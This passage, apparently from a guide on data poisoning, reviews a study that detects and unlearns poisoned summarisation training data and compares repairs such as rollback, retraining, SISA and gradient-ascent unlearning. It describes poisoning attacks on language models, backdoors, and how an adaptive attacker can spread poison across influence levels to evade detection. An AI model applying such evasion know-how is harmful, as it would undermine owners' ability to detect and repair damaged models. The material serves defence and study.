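*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies both tracing and repair, using nine models that summarise documents and six public datasets. Its attacks alter summaries in the training data to reverse the document's sentiment, add abusive language, change a fact or introduce bias against a social group. None of these attacks uses a trigger, so the damage appears in everyday use, which makes them closer to erosion than backdoor attacks are.

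Their repair has three stages. They score every training example with DataInf and keep the 20 per cent with the most influence. They check those for the four kinds of damage, for instance by testing whether a summary contradicts its document. Then they run training backwards on the examples that fail:

new weights = old weights + α × (gradient of the loss on the bad examples)

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce the loss. Adding the gradient for the bad examples instead makes the model worse at reproducing them, which is meant to cancel what it learned from them. The steps are small, and the process stops if summaries of clean documents get too much worse.

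When 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, the first two stages found 84 to 94 per cent of the poisoned examples, and 86 to 96 per cent of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh then compared several repairs. "Recovery" in the table is the share of poisoned cases in which the model no longer showed the bad behaviour.

| Repair | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bad examples and retrain | 100% | 18 minutes |
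| Unlearn by running training backwards | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
| Retrain only the affected parts of a divided model (SISA) | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Delete the parts of the model most active on bad examples | 70.0% | 8 minutes |

Unlearning saved only four minutes compared with retraining and left about one case in seven unrepaired. Scoring the examples took another 14 minutes, but an owner who retrains also has to find the bad examples first. Thota and Nilizadeh say elsewhere that unlearning takes a quarter to a sixth of the resources retraining does, which doesn't fit these averages. That estimate may be closer for the larger models, where the one-time scoring took about three hours, each round of unlearning took eight minutes, and each retraining took several hours. Retraining's perfect score also looks too good, because the detector misses about a tenth of the poison, so that test may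 have used the true list of bad examples.

As a side effect of the poisoning, the models began to copy sentences from the documents instead of summarising them in new words. The usual quality score didn't reflect this change. On a scale where higher means more copying, clean models scored about 0.59 to 0.71, poisoned ones 0.77 to 0.90 and repaired ones 0.62 to 0.74.

An attacker who knew about the defence could hide some of the poison by spreading it evenly across high, medium and low influence. The detector then found 73.8 per cent of it, down from 90.4 per cent. The study gives conflicting figures for recovery under such attacks, 78 to 82 per cent in one place and about 90 per cent in another. The detector may not work as well on other tasks, since DataInf was one of the weakest methods in tests by Li and colleagues.

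The detector would be less precise if poisoned examples were rarer, as any screening method would be. If ten of 10,000 examples were poisoned and the detection and false alarm rates stayed about the same, the detector would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 111 good examples, so the owner would mostly be unlearning good data.

Thota and Nilizadeh offer a separate test for owners who have the model but not its data. They slightly alter the opening sentences of documents and measure how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary. Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones between 8.2 and 10.9, so a threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly. Thota and Nilizadeh didn't report testing models trained on data with honest mistakes, and such models might score just as high.

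### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier model | Minutes, plus the loss of later improvements | High, if the earlier model predates the damage |
| Drop the suspect data and retrain | One training run | High for the data removed, none for bad data that the search missed |
| Unlearn the suspect data | Less than a training run for large models | Moderate, and only tests can show whether it worked |
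| Recheck all the data and retrain | For the insurer, 833 hours of reading and a training run | Highest, if the people checking can recognise the errors |

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the best first step because it stops the harm while the investigation continues. If the system recovers, the cause lies in whatever the owner reversed. The right version to restore is one that predates the damage, which may have entered long before the alarm. If a contractor supplied false labels in February and the alarm sounds in September, every model trained since February is suspect. The problem will return at the next retraining unless someone removes the false labels.

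Removing the suspect data and retraining is the simplest lasting repair for a small model. The owner often doesn't need to find every false label. The insurer could discard the whole suspect batch unread and would lose only one fortieth of its letters. It should first check that the batch doesn't contain most of the examples of some rare kind of letter.

An owner can reduce the computation needed for later removals by dividing the data in advance, as SISA does. It splits the training data into, say, ten parts and trains a separate model on each, so removing an example means retraining only one model. But removing 20 bad examples spread at random would mean retraining an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8, of the ten models. Dividing the data by supplier would keep one supplier's poison in one part, though each model would then be trained on only one supplier's kind of data.

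Unlearning makes most sense when retraining is very expensive. Exact unlearning makes the model give the same predictions as one that never saw the data, while approximate unlearning keeps the difference within a chosen limit. Retraining is the standard way to do exact unlearning. In *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the devices that trained a model together use their stored past updates to estimate how training would have gone without the malicious participants, and make exact corrections at intervals and at the end. The recovered model was comparable to a retrained one and took much less time to produce, but the method requires the devices to have saved their updates from the start.

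NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but points out that this works only during training and can't repair an existing model. The owner can train such a model further on corrective examples, which weakened the backdoors described earlier, but this requires knowing which behaviour to correct.

After any of these repairs, the owner should repeat the acceptance test with the original trusted model as the baseline, because almost any repair would look successful next to the damaged model.

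### When to rebuild everything

The attacker may have wanted the insurer to spend 833 hours rereading all its data, and a false threat could provoke that response as easily as a real attack. Rechecking the data and training a new model, though it feels like the safe choice, also has no lasting benefit unless the insurer first closes the attacker's route.

A sample can often show that a full recheck is unnecessary. Suppose the insurer has traced the trouble to one batch and wants to know whether the other 97,500 letters are sound. Rereading all of them would take about 812 hours, but rereading 1,000 chosen at random would take just over eight. If none of the 1,000 has a false label, the share of false labels among the 97,500 is very probably below 3/1,000, or about 290 letters. That many false labels scattered over the whole dataset would hardly change the model's decisions. The insurer should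 take extra samples from rare kinds of letter, where a few dozen false labels could still do harm.

The same result is less reassuring if the attacker may have planted a backdoor, because 290 examples could be more than enough to create one. A full rebuild is then easier to justify for the fraud model, where a backdoor could let through expensive fraudulent claims, than for the model that sorts mail.

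A rebuild is also right when the owner can't establish how far the damage goes. If an intruder could edit the logs, the hashes and the test set as well as the training data, the owner has no trustworthy baseline, and any tracing would rely on evidence the intruder may have falsified. The new model then has to be built from sources the intruder couldn't reach, such as old backups or the original letters.

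A model's owner should weigh the cost of computing separately from the cost of labour. For a small model that trains in 18 minutes, there is little reason to risk unlearning, because the owner can retrain as often as it likes on data it already trusts. Having people reread the data is the expensive part. For a large language model, a training run may cost far more than checking one suspect source, so the owner should seriously try rollback or unlearning before retraining.

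Repairing the model doesn't alone restore confidence in it. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Claude Code's heaviest users had cancelled their subscriptions over the spring faults, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. One welcomed Anthropic's explanation but still didn't trust it. No attacker was involved, yet the company lost some of the trust that an erosion attack aims to destroy. The insurer could lose trust the same way if it repaired its model quietly. Its clerks would have no reason to stop reading every letter until someone showed them the current error rate, measured on a sample they had helped to label.
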